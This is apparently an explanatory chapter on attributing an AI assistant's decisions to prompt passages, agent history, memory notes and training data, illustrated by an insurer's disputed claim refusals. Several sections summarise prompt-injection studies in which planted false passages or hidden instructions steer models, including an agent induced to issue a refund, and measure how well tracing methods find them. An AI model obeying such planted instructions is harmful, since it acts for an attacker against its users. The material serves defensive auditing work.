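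The method starts with an answer the model has already written. It then makes shortened contexts by dropping each sentence with a probability of one half. For each shortened context, the method gives the model the remaining sentences followed by the original answer, and the model computes how probable that answer would have been. Computing this probability involves no random draws, so one call per context is enough.

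The last step fits a simple equation to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was kept and 0 if it was removed, and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer. The left side is the logit, which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so any value of the sum on the right corresponds to a valid probability. The weight $w_i$ is sentence $i$'s score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This sparsity suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

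In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Thirty-two random removals were enough to show that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone. So few removals can suffice because the number needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

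Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate such scores with two measures. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls when they remove the $k$ highest-scoring sentences. A bigger drop means the method found sentences that mattered more. For the linear datamodeling score, they remove new random sets of sentences, predict the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, and compare the predicted order with the actual order. A score of 1 means the two orders match perfectly.

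They tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks: questions about a whole Wikipedia article, questions that need several documents, and news summaries. With 32 removals, it matched or beat scores based on single removals, attention, gradients and similarity of meaning, and more removals could improve it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) repeated the two measures on the same benchmarks with Llama-3-8B and two newer models. ContextCite's linear datamodeling score ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. It was lowest on the several-document questions with Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested.

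Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that attributing an answer with 32 removals takes 32 times as much computation as generating it. The calls can run in parallel, and the same removals can be used for every statement in the answer. The insurer could make fewer calls if its assistant stated the verdict first and its vendor revealed token probabilities. A single call would then give the probability of a refusal, so testing all 256 subsets of the eight passages would take 256 calls instead of 5,120.

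Duplicates cause trouble here too, because a sum of separate weights can't represent "either copy is enough". Suppose the insurer fits the equation to the four combinations of P6 and P7, without LASSO's penalty. Both copies get a weight of about 1.8, so the method flags the two passages that single removals missed. But it predicts refusal in 38% of runs with neither copy, when the actual rate was 20%, and in 79% of runs with one copy, when the actual rate was 90%. More copies make this worse, because if a fact appears in five places, a random removal takes out all five only once in 32 times. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few removals to check the equation's predictions before trusting its scores.

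### Sentences that depend on one another

Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. Suppose P4 reads: "The dishwasher hose was dry. The supply pipe behind it had corroded. It had been leaking for two months." Without the second sentence, the final "it" seems to refer to the hose. The removed sentence's score then combines the effect of losing a fact with the effect of introducing a false one. The insurer largely avoided this by removing whole passages, though its test can't show which sentence in a passage mattered. Removing single words is probably worse, and ContextCite's predictions were less accurate when Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried it.

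Sentences in the answer also depend on one another. Suppose the recommendation reads, "The leak lasted two months. The exclusion therefore applies." When ContextCite scores the second sentence, it leaves the first in place. The first sentence still supplies "two months", so the second remains probable even without P4, and P4 gets a low score for a conclusion that depends on it.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a closely related mistake, the "self-attribution fallacy". Earlier words of an answer influence later ones, but that influence doesn't explain how the prompt led to the answer. The same method can give different scores depending on whether it is meant to explain the influence of the earlier words or of the prompt. An investigator using ContextCite should therefore also score the earlier sentence and follow the chain back to P4.

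The insurer's removal test avoids this problem because the model wrote the whole recommendation again in every run, so a passage could influence the answer through any sentence. The difference matters most for models that reason at length before answering. By the time such a model writes "refuse", its reasoning may have made that verdict almost certain. Scoring only that word while holding the reasoning fixed could then make every passage look unimportant.

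### Facts the model already knew

Another possible explanation for P1's low score is that the model learned the usual slow-leak exclusion in training. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its contents.

Trinh and colleagues tested this by training three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then giving them multiple-choice questions with six passages each. Three passages came from the training texts and three from texts the researchers had held back from training. After the extra training, ContextCite and two other methods that rely on the answer's probability gave the passages lower scores and ranked them differently. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most, agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56.

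Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had seen in training. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The insurer therefore can't use current scores to tell whether the exclusion came from P1 or from training. Better rules for turning scores into labels might improve on the ones the researchers devised, and the models may have seen some of the held-back material before the experiment.

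Trinh and colleagues treat the changed scores as a failure, since a passage that helps a model answer correctly should score highly whether or not the model had already learned the fact. That standard is reasonable for a tool that selects evidence for a reader. But a lower score can be correct as a measure of influence, because removing a passage affects the answer less when the model has already learned what it contains. The mistake would be to treat the low score as proof that the passage is irrelevant or doesn't support the answer.

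The insurer can learn more about P1 by changing it instead of removing it. It could replace the clause with one that covers slow leaks and run the claim another 20 times. If the refusals fell sharply, the clause must be affecting the assistant's answers, even though removing it doesn't change how often the assistant refuses. If the refusals stayed at 18, the assistant would be ignoring the terms of this household's policy, which is a more serious fault than a misleading citation.

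### Searching a long context in groups

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by scoring groups of passages before single ones. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it first divides them into eight groups of 25 and estimates a Shapley value for each group. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, scores the halves and repeats the process. After six rounds, each of the five remaining groups contains one passage. The search needs far fewer model calls than scoring all 200 passages separately, because no round compares more than ten groups.

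TracLLM then changes the scores to make important passages stand out. It averages only the largest fifth of a passage's effects across the sampled orders, rather than all of them. It also scores each passage with several methods and keeps the highest score. Both changes help to find passages that may have influenced the answer, but the results are no longer Shapley values and can't be read as shares of responsibility.

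To test the method, the researchers planted five false passages for each question in a document store, each able to produce a chosen wrong answer, and had the search return 50 passages. Only 24% to 34% of the passages identified by removing one at a time were false, because removing one false passage usually left four others that could produce the same answer. The share was 71% to 82% for sampled Shapley values and 78% to 89% for TracLLM.

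A much simpler method did almost as well. It gives the model one passage at a time and checks how probable the original answer is. This took about two seconds per answer and reached 75% to 87%, while TracLLM took 96 to 144 seconds. But the simpler method fails when an answer needs two passages together. If P1 excludes leaks of more than 14 days and P4 reports a leak of two months, neither passage alone justifies a refusal. Removing either one would show that the answer depends on both, so an investigator can test each passage both by removing it and by using it alone, with little computation.

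TracLLM normally needs the probability of the original answer, which hosted models may not provide. Wang and colleagues report that it also works to generate a new answer from each reduced context and measure how many of its word sequences match the original. But word overlap can mislead in a claims decision, because a reworded refusal registers as a change, while a letter that swaps "refuse" for "pay" registers as almost none. For a single decision, it is better to count verdicts, as the insurer did, which also requires no probabilities.

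Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation needed to measure the effect of removing one passage at a time. AttriBoT, one of the methods that Trinh and colleagues tested, approximates this effect for each passage. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists existing shortcuts, including reusing earlier calculations and substituting a smaller model. It also studies how many model calls are needed to approximate all these effects with a guarantee, assuming the model behaves stably. Such work could help with very long contexts, but even exact calculations of single removals would have given P6 and P7 scores close to zero.

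### Attention and other internal signals

As a language model processes text, it calculates attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the internal representation of the current one. Anyone who can run the model can feed it the saved prompt and answer and read these weights. The simplest method averages the weights between each passage's tokens and the answer's tokens.

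*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) corrects two weaknesses in this average. First, attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, so averaging over a whole passage dilutes the signal. AttnTrace instead averages only the five highest attention weights in each passage. Second, attention spreads out when several passages lead to the same answer. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on 30 random selections, each with 40% of the passages, so that these passages appear together less often, and averages the results.

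The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for AttnTrace and competing methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The first task is the one with five false passages among 50. In the second, the researchers hid the same malicious instruction in five places in a long document. Each method names five passages, and precision is the share of those that were planted. The ranges cover three datasets for each task.

| Method | False passages: precision | Seconds | Hidden instructions: precision | Seconds |
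|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.24–0.34 | 19–33 | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.74–0.87 | 2 | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 |
| ContextCite | 0.74–0.83 | 102–180 | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 |
| TracLLM | 0.78–0.89 | 96–144 | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 |
| Average attention | 0.75–0.87 | 1 | 0.72–0.81 | 2–3 |
| AT2 | 0.60–0.66 | 1–2 | 0.86–0.95 | 3–4 |
| AttnTrace | 0.89–0.96 | 6–9 | 0.96–0.99 | 19–44 |
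| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.61–0.74 | 1 | 0.21–0.25 | 2–3 |

ContextCite's times would be shorter with its software's default of 64 removals. The researchers used 500 to match the amount of computation TracLLM uses. AT2 is a later method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues. According to *Tokengeist* (2026), it uses the results of removals to learn how to combine signals from the model's attention heads, the separate units that calculate attention. It can then score new answers without further removals, but what it learned may not carry over to a different task.

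All these figures come from planted attacks, because only then do researchers know the right answer. A planted passage usually has a strong effect on the output, whereas a genuine document may only tip a close decision. ContextCite ranked the malicious sentence first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. One attack on another model only added a wrong reference to "10-ball" to an otherwise normal answer about a pool player, and ContextCite did not rank that malicious sentence first. The old memo in the household's claim may be more like the second case.

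Researchers have repeatedly warned that attention scores alone are unreliable evidence of what a model used, as *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) notes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention nearly matched ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The best evidence for AttnTrace is therefore a removal test, in which hidden instructions succeeded in 77% of cases before the researchers removed the five passages AttnTrace named, and in 1% afterward. An investigator with a long context could likewise use attention to pick candidate passages, then remove them to test whether the answer changes.

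Some methods use hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. TokenShapley combines these with Shapley-style scores. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, its scores changed only slightly when the models learned the facts in training, even though the passages' effect changed, so they don't measure influence as the insurer needs it. TokenShapley was also poor at predicting the effect of removing text, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.11 to 0.56 on the three main benchmarks, compared with ContextCite's 0.77 to 0.97.

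Trinh and colleagues point out that both of ContextCite's quality measures favour methods built on removals. They added a measure that checks whether the model still answers correctly when it is given only the top-ranked passages, and when those passages are removed. TracLLM did best on this measure in seven of nine comparisons. With Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages out of six recovered all the accuracy gained from the full context, but removing them lost only 44% of that gain, because the other three could supply much of the same information. No method was best on every measure, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor used for its accuracy figure.

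Attention weights and hidden states are available only to someone who can run the model, which rules out most hosted models. In AttnTrace, Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in to trace the effects of hidden instructions on answers from GPT-5, Claude Haiku 3.5 and other hosted models. They found 87% to 92% of the planted passages. Removing the passages they found cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero.

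A stand-in model works well for hidden instructions because the same instruction misleads many models. But an old memo's influence on a borderline claim may be specific to the insurer's model. Before relying on a stand-in, the insurer should give it the household's full prompt and check whether it also recommends refusal. If it usually recommends payment, its attention weights can't explain why the insurer's model recommended refusal.

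## Testing what an agent's actions depended on

An agent works in several steps, and what it reads early on affects what it looks for later. Removing a passage from one prompt was enough to test the insurer's one-step recommendation, but the same test can miss most of a document's influence on an agent. Suppose the assistant had instead handled the household's claim in three steps: opening the 2019 memo about the earlier claim, searching the document store for exclusions, and then drafting the refusal.

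If the insurer deletes the memo from the drafting prompt, the prompt still contains everything the assistant found because it had read the memo. The memo argues that the slow-leak exclusion applies, so the assistant searched for that exclusion and got back reasons to refuse. Without the memo, it might have searched for the cause of the leak and found the plumber's invoice. To measure the memo's whole effect, the insurer has to return to the moment when the assistant opened it and let the later steps happen again. Its results might look like this:

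| Change | Refusals in 20 runs with the change | Refusals in 20 runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memo deleted from the drafting prompt, search results kept | 16 | 19 |
| Blank page in place of the memo when the assistant opens it, later steps run again | 5 | 18 |

An investigator who ran only the first test would have concluded that the memo didn't matter. The second test shows that it had a large effect, mostly by changing the search.

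An agent's run is hard to repeat because the systems it used may have changed. The insurer may have closed the migration site and rebuilt the index since the refusal. Each step can also turn out differently by chance. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of going the same way again, a complete rerun matches the original only about 60% of the time.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a failure recurs when a task is rerun, using 536 failed runs of web tasks by groups of agents. When they reran a task from the start, the same failure recurred 68% of the time, even with the model's temperature at zero. When they replayed the recorded results for the early steps and ran only the rest live, the figure rose to 81%, but about one continuation in five still didn't reproduce the failure.

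### Replay step by step

1. Restore the agent and its surroundings as they were just before the step in question.
2. Change one thing, either an observation (what a tool returned) or an action (what the agent did).
3. Let the same model continue to the end, say 20 times.
4. Continue equally often from the same restored state without the change.
5. Compare how often each set reaches the outcome, which the investigator defined beforehand.

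An investigator can restore an agent's state from a snapshot or rebuild it by running the agent's software again with recorded answers. Luan and colleagues' system, SymTrace, rebuilds the state by intercepting each call to the model or a tool and returning the recorded result if the request matches the record. If it doesn't match, the replay stops. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that lets developers choose which calls to answer from the record and which to run live. In tests with six recorded failures and simulated model calls, recording added 23 microseconds per call, so the delay is little reason not to record. Replaying everything from the record gave identical results in all 20 runs, but such a replay can't show which data influenced the agent, because the model doesn't run and so can't respond to a change.

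Recorded answers also don't cover anything new the agent does. Without the memo, the assistant writes a different search query, and the record has no results for it. The insurer therefore needs a working copy of the index from the day of the claim. It also has to block the memo's second copy, or the new search may return it.

Testing only one decision takes less compute. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) hold the earlier steps fixed, edit what the model sees at one point, and sample its next action several times without continuing the run. The insurer could check whether the memo changed the search query this way with 40 model calls. It would still have to show separately that the new query changes the verdict.

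### A run as a causal chain

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run as

$$s_0 \rightarrow a_1 \rightarrow o_1 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow a_n \rightarrow o_n \rightarrow y$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $a_k$ is the agent's action at step $k$, $o_k$ is what the tool returned, and $y$ scores the outcome between 0 and 1. The model draws each action at random, with probabilities that depend on everything before it. Shah defines five interventions on this chain, after each of which the agent decides all later steps afresh:

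| Intervention | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|
| Resample the action | Let the assistant choose its search query again from the same context |
| Force an action | Make it search for "cause of leak" |
| Replace an observation | Return a blank page instead of the memo |
| Edit the context | Delete the handler's remark from the history |
| Swap the model | Let a newer release take over from the search onwards |

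Replacing an observation or editing the context tests whether that data influenced the agent. Resampling the agent's decision at a step, with the data unchanged, shows how much the outcome still depended on that decision.

Resampling can make a harmless step seem to matter. Suppose the assistant had looked up the policy number before it opened the memo. Resampling the lookup also gives the assistant another chance to skip the memo, so refusals fall even though the lookup didn't cause them. Shah's remedy is to look for the point of commitment, the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In one of his examples, a customer sends a support agent a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to refund, makes the refund call and writes a polite confirmation. The rule should pick the decision, because the outcome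 was already settled by the time of the refund call.

For the household's claim, suppose resampling gives 12 refusals in 20 continuations at the opening of the memo, 18 at the search and 19 at the draft. The rule picks the opening of the memo, because two or fewer changed outcomes in 20 could be noise. But with 200 continuations at each step and the same rates, the draft's 5% rate of changed outcomes would be clearly above zero, and the rule would pick the draft instead. An investigator should therefore also set a minimum effect size, such as 20 percentage points, before using the rule.

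Some outcomes need two steps to go wrong together. For these, Shah estimates Shapley values across steps, holding some steps to their recorded actions while the model decides the others again. He tested this on an artificial three-step process that failed only if two particular steps both failed. The exact total effect was 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps went wrong 30% of the time when the model decided afresh, because $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$. The exact share of each is then

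$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.455$$

Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two relevant steps and about zero for the irrelevant one. Resampling one step at a time would give 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, which together overstate the total. These checks used artificial processes with known answers. Shah used simulated tools throughout, so the method's accuracy on a working claims system is unknown.

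### The paired placebo

An agent that gets a second chance may do better for no particular reason. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, remove this effect with a placebo. They restore the state before a chosen step, put in a replacement action and let the agent continue $k$ times. They then do the same with the agent's own original action, and call the difference between the two success rates causal repair:

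$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{r - p}{k}$$

Here $r$ is the number of continuations that complete the task after the replacement, and $p$ is the number that do so after the original action. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at random steps, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Without this placebo, a researcher could have credited those successes to a worthless diagnosis.

Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where a program checked every refund to the cent. The researchers kept 62 failures that recurred reliably and averaged 66 steps. They gave thirteen current models the full transcript of each failed run, told them that it had failed, and asked each model to name one step and one replacement action. With five continuations on each side, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest, at 32.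 No difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and there were five failures that no model repaired. On these stable failures, diagnosis after the fact found a repair that worked roughly half the time at best.

In one run of 44 steps, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven models corrected the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of the five placebo continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, but three of the five placebo continuations did, so its correction made things worse.

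A correction can repair an outcome without identifying its cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. If an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, a correction at either step can fix the refund. The insurer could "repair" any refusal by replacing the draft with an approval letter, but it would learn nothing about the data behind the refusal. To test influence, it should change what the assistant read and then let the assistant act without further intervention. Data the agent never read can matter too. In 17 of the 33 failures that involved images, the agent had never opened an attachment, and those failures were easier to repair because the correction only had to make the agent open it.

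Five continuations are enough for an average over 62 runs but not for a single disputed claim. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) replayed 172 steps of a text game about household chores, with 16 continuations for the original action and 16 for each of four alternatives. The effect was clearly different from zero at only three steps. This doesn't mean that replay fails, because many of the true effects may have been small. Twenty runs are enough to detect the insurer's drop from 18 refusals to 5, but they wouldn't be enough to detect a drop from 18 to 14.

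### Notes in memory

Replay can also test whether the assistant's actions depended on its April note about damp on the estate. *DriftGuard* (2026) runs three pairs of replays for each suspect memory item. In each pair, one replay uses the original item and the other uses a version that keeps the harmless content but removes the suspect part. Both start from the same saved state with the same random seed, and a majority vote decides the result. This is a reasonable way to flag problems in a system with thousands of notes, but three pairs are weak evidence about one household.

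In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead keep every value in the memory but rearrange the values. They gave GPT-6 Astra a history of strategies and their scores. Swapping scores between strategies changed its choices, but moving intact strategy-score pairs to other positions didn't. The insurer could attach the damp note to a different estate and see whether the refusals move to that estate. Xu and colleagues also correct for chance by making identical calls twice. If decisions differ in 30% of comparisons between the original and altered memories, but in 12% of comparisons between identical calls, the alteration accounts for 18 percentage points.

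### Proving that the restored state matches

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) set a stricter standard in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, a workshop paper from Salesforce. They require anyone who claims that an agent acted because of something in its history to freeze the agent's state, change only that part of the history and run the agent on from there, or to use a method that others have checked against such runs. They also require a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with an uninterrupted run. Several methods, including Causal Agent Replay, already make such interventions, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reports this rate.

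Restored copies of a test environment can match one another and still differ from the original run. In one test, researchers saved 24 states of an environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state five times. A hash check found the copies identical, and all five copies of each state then behaved alike. But the copies differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The environment took its random failures from a long sequence of numbers, and the snapshot didn't include the environment's position in that sequence. Every copy therefore started again from the beginning of the sequence, which gave the copies the same failures as one another but not always the same as the uninterrupted run. Once the researchers saved the position as well, the copies matched the uninterrupted run in all 24 states.

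In another environment, the software kept using the copy of the database already in its memory after the files were restored, and it gave no error. An insurer could likewise test the household's claim against today's documents without noticing.

The test has a large gap, because a fixed program chose the actions and no language model took part. The final result was also the same in every run, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't shown that such mismatches change what a model decides. They accept that comparing two sets of continuations from one restored state is still valid for that state. The certificate connects that state to the household's actual claim.

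Exact agreement may be impossible with a vendor-hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of four repeated calls gave the same text. On a model they served themselves, all 34 repeated calls did. With a hosted model, the insurer can instead compare how often a test claim is refused in 150 uninterrupted runs and in 150 runs that are stopped and restored halfway. If the true refusal rate is 90% both ways, this gives about an 80% chance of showing that the two rates differ by less than ten percentage points. ReplayRCA uses a simpler check, repeating every recorded action before each intervention and confirming that each observation matches byte for byte. This works because its simulated shop has no hidden randomness.

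### What to save and what not to repeat

An ordinary trace lets someone read a run but not necessarily restart it. Besides a full record of the decision, with the complete result of every model and tool call in order, replay of the household's claim would need:

- the agent's own software, as it was that day;
- the document store, index and databases as they stood that day, in a form the assistant can query;
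- every memory note as it stood at the start of the run, including those the assistant didn't read;
- the date and time the assistant was given, since a rule about late notification gives a different answer six months later;
- the position of any random sequence that the software uses.

The insurer could keep one copy of the index per rebuild and record which copy each claim used. Copying the whole index for every claim would be wasteful.

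Restoring a saved state doesn't reverse what the agent did outside it, such as making payments or sending emails, so 20 live continuations could send the household 20 letters. In ReplayRCA's simulated shop, the irreversible actions are refunds, cancellations, emails, stock adjustments and declaring the task complete. An insurer should add reports to a fraud register, deletions, and writes to the assistant's live memory, which could affect how it handles other people's claims. A lookup can also have consequences if it leaves a mark on someone's credit file.

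The duplicate checks that payment systems often use are weak protection against paying twice during a replay. The experiments in *ACRFence* (2026) show that agents write different tool calls after a restore, so a check that looks for similar requests can treat a repeated payment as a new one. The test only needs to count the attempt to pay, so the insurer should run the replay in a sealed copy of its systems, where a stand-in for the payment tool returns a realistic reply and sends no money.

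### Reading the transcript instead

Replaying long runs takes a lot of computation. Testing every step of a 60-step run, with 20 continuations on each side of the comparison, takes about 73,000 model calls. A model can read the whole transcript in one call. This requires no restored state and works on old runs that nobody prepared for replay. For an insurer with thousands of claims to review, reading transcripts is the only practical way to start.

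Models' accuracy at identifying the decisive steps in an agent's run depends heavily on how researchers measure it. When models had to name the exact step that human annotators had marked as decisive, the first results on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, were 25.5% on automatically generated runs and 8.8% on hand-crafted ones. *FALAT* (2026) reaches 46.0% and 29.1%. The best single model it was compared with, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 38.8% and 18.9%, but that model is now well out of date.

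A method can also score well without identifying what caused a failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that always picks the last step, without reading anything, matched the labels in 67% to 96% of cases. In most of the failures the agent gave up, and by convention the label then goes on the step where it stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. In ReplayRCA, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step cut its causal repair from 45 points to 28.

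Agreement between models about which step caused a failure is weak evidence that they are right. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of ReplayRCA's failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing them. Zhang found only a weak correlation (median 0.11) between a model's judgements of the steps in a run and the effects that replay measured, though the replay measurements were noisy.

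Counting what appears in many transcripts can also mislead, because something may be common in unsafe runs only because it is common in all runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 runs in which an attack had led an agent to act unsafely. The attack had arrived through an outside service's reply in 84.9% of them, but the benchmark's designers had put it there in 84.6% of the tasks, so the count is little evidence that such replies are especially dangerous. Similarly, if 85% of all claims had a surveyor's report, finding one behind 85% of the insurer's refusals would be little evidence that the reports led to the refusals.

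These benchmarks test whether a method can find where a run went wrong, not which document influenced it, so their percentages don't transfer directly to the household's claim. Transcripts should be used as they are in *DoVer* (2025), which treats a diagnosis from the logs as a hypothesis and tests it by intervening. The insurer could have a model read the transcripts of all 300 claims that involved the faulty moisture meter, then replay the disputed ones at the steps the model identifies. If a transcript points to the memo but replay shows no effect, the insurer should check the restoration and look for duplicates before it rules out the memo. If it no longer has the old index and can't replay the claim, it should describe the memo to the household as a suspected influence.

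## Tracing influence from training data

Removing passages can only reveal influences that are in the prompt. Suppose a second household claims for a slow leak behind a shower, and the insurer's assistant recommends refusal in 16 of 20 runs. The insurer removes all eight passages and still gets 16 refusals. It then removes the standing instructions, the memory notes and the handler's opinion, leaving only a description of the leak and a request for a recommendation, and the count hardly changes. No exclusion appears anywhere in the context, so the rule that slow leaks aren't covered probably came from the model's training.

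The model can't be searched for the source of that rule. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, point out that a model's parameters don't link back to the training data, and that major developers keep the origins of their data secret. How far the insurer can get depends on who trained the model:

- If the insurer trained the model, or fine-tuned it (trained an existing model further on a smaller collection), it has the files and can train again without some of them.
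- If the model is open and its developer has published the training data, anyone can search the text, but few organisations could afford to repeat the training.
- If a vendor hosts the model and doesn't disclose the data, the insurer can only test how the model behaves and read what the vendor publishes.

Many AI systems are vendors' models that organisations have fine-tuned on their own data. An insurer with such a system can investigate its own fine-tuning data but not the vendor's training data.

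### Training again without 50 files

Suppose the insurer had fine-tuned its assistant on 5,000 past claim files, and handlers had decided 50 of them under the 2019 memo, which the insurer later withdrew. Write $D$ for all the files, $Z$ for those 50, $x$ for the shower claim and $y$ for a refusal. The influence of the 50 files is

$$\Delta(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid x, \theta(D))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid x, \theta(D \setminus Z))\big]$$

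Here $\theta(D)$ stands for the parameters that training on $D$ produces, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over repeated training runs. This applies the definition of influence directly, so a difference that chance can't explain is evidence of influence and not just of resemblance.

The insurer trains five models on all the files and five without the 50 refusals. It also trains five without 50 other refusals, picked at random from similar water-damage claims, because removing any 50 refusals might make a model more likely to approve claims. Each model then decides the bare claim 100 times.

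| Training files | Refusals in 100 runs, for each of five models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 88, 74, 93, 69, 81 | 81 |
| Without the 50 memo files | 52, 71, 38, 60, 44 | 53 |
| Without 50 other refusals | 79, 90, 72, 85, 74 | 80 |

The memo files raised the refusal rate by 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 45. Removing the other refusals made almost no difference. If the vendor's model refuses 30 times in 100 before any fine-tuning, the insurer can't trace that part of the tendency to refuse any further.

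The models within each row differ only in their random seed, which sets the order of the files and some starting values. An insurer that trained only one model with the memo files and one without could have got 69 refusals from the first and 71 from the second, and concluded that the memo didn't matter. Running those two models another 1,000 times wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because it would only have measured the same two models more precisely.

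*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes how training files tend to affect a newly trained model, which averages over many runs show, from how they affected one particular model. The household may want to know how the 50 files affected the model that refused its claim. To find out, the insurer has to repeat the original training run with the same seed, file order and settings, changing only those files, which it can do only if it saved those details. It should still run the comparison with 50 other files, because in an unstable training run any small change can shift the result.

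If the files average 2,000 tokens, one pass through them is 10 million tokens, so 15 training runs are feasible. Nobody would repeat a large model's original training that many times, but researchers have done this kind of retraining with small models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models of a 2019 design from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences their filters identified as having a chosen property. One property was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). The largest model trained on everything preferred the correct sentence in 86% of 100 pairs, compared with 54%, close to chance, for the one trained without those sentences.

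Facts were much harder to remove. For each fact that a model had learned from Wikipedia, such as the capital of Poland, Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that named both Poland and Warsaw, and for rarer names also those that mentioned only one of the pair. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts it had known but gained about 160 others. Removal can produce gains because taking out "Warsaw", for example, also removes a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

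The insurer should therefore be careful with a negative result. If handlers had copied the memo's reasoning into later files without mentioning the memo, a model could learn the same rule from those files, and removing the 50 would have little effect.

### Influence functions

Testing each of the 5,000 files separately would take at least 5,000 more training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

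$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z', \theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

Here $z$ is a training file and $z'$ is the output to explain, such as the sentence recommending refusal. The loss $L$ is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, lists how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the file and the refusal have similar gradients, changing the parameters to make the file more probable also makes the refusal more probable. The Hessian, $H$, describes how the loss curves, and its inverse corrects for how easily different parameters move. A positive score predicts that the refusal would become less probable if the insurer trained without the file.

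The score is an approximation for several reasons. The formula gives the effect of reducing a file's weight very slightly, and the method extrapolates linearly from that to removing the file. The method also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. For a model with seven billion parameters, the Hessian would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so software has to use a rough substitute. Adding up the scores of single files can also miss their combined effect, because any one of the 50 memo files may be redundant while the other 49 remain, just as either copy of the memo was redundant in the first household's prompt.

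Sindlinger and colleagues checked three versions of the method against their retrained models. For cases where removing the relevant sentences had changed the model's answer, they looked at the ten sentences each version scored highest. With the best version, 30% to 86% of those sentences had the relevant property, depending on which of four grammatical properties was tested. For facts, the share was at most 35%. Most of the high-scoring Wikipedia sentences named only one of the two things the fact connected.

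Some of those apparent misses may be real influences, because a model can learn from sentences that never state the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. One checks whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. The other checks whether the method predicts the outputs of models retrained on different subsets of the data, and only this kind measures influence.

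Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, has the best result on that stricter test. It computes the influence function exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and retrained it after dropping different random 1% subsets of the data. MAGIC's predictions of the model's loss had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual values, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. The insurer's 50 files are also 1% of its data, but they share one line of reasoning, so the prediction could be less accurate for them than for a random 1%.

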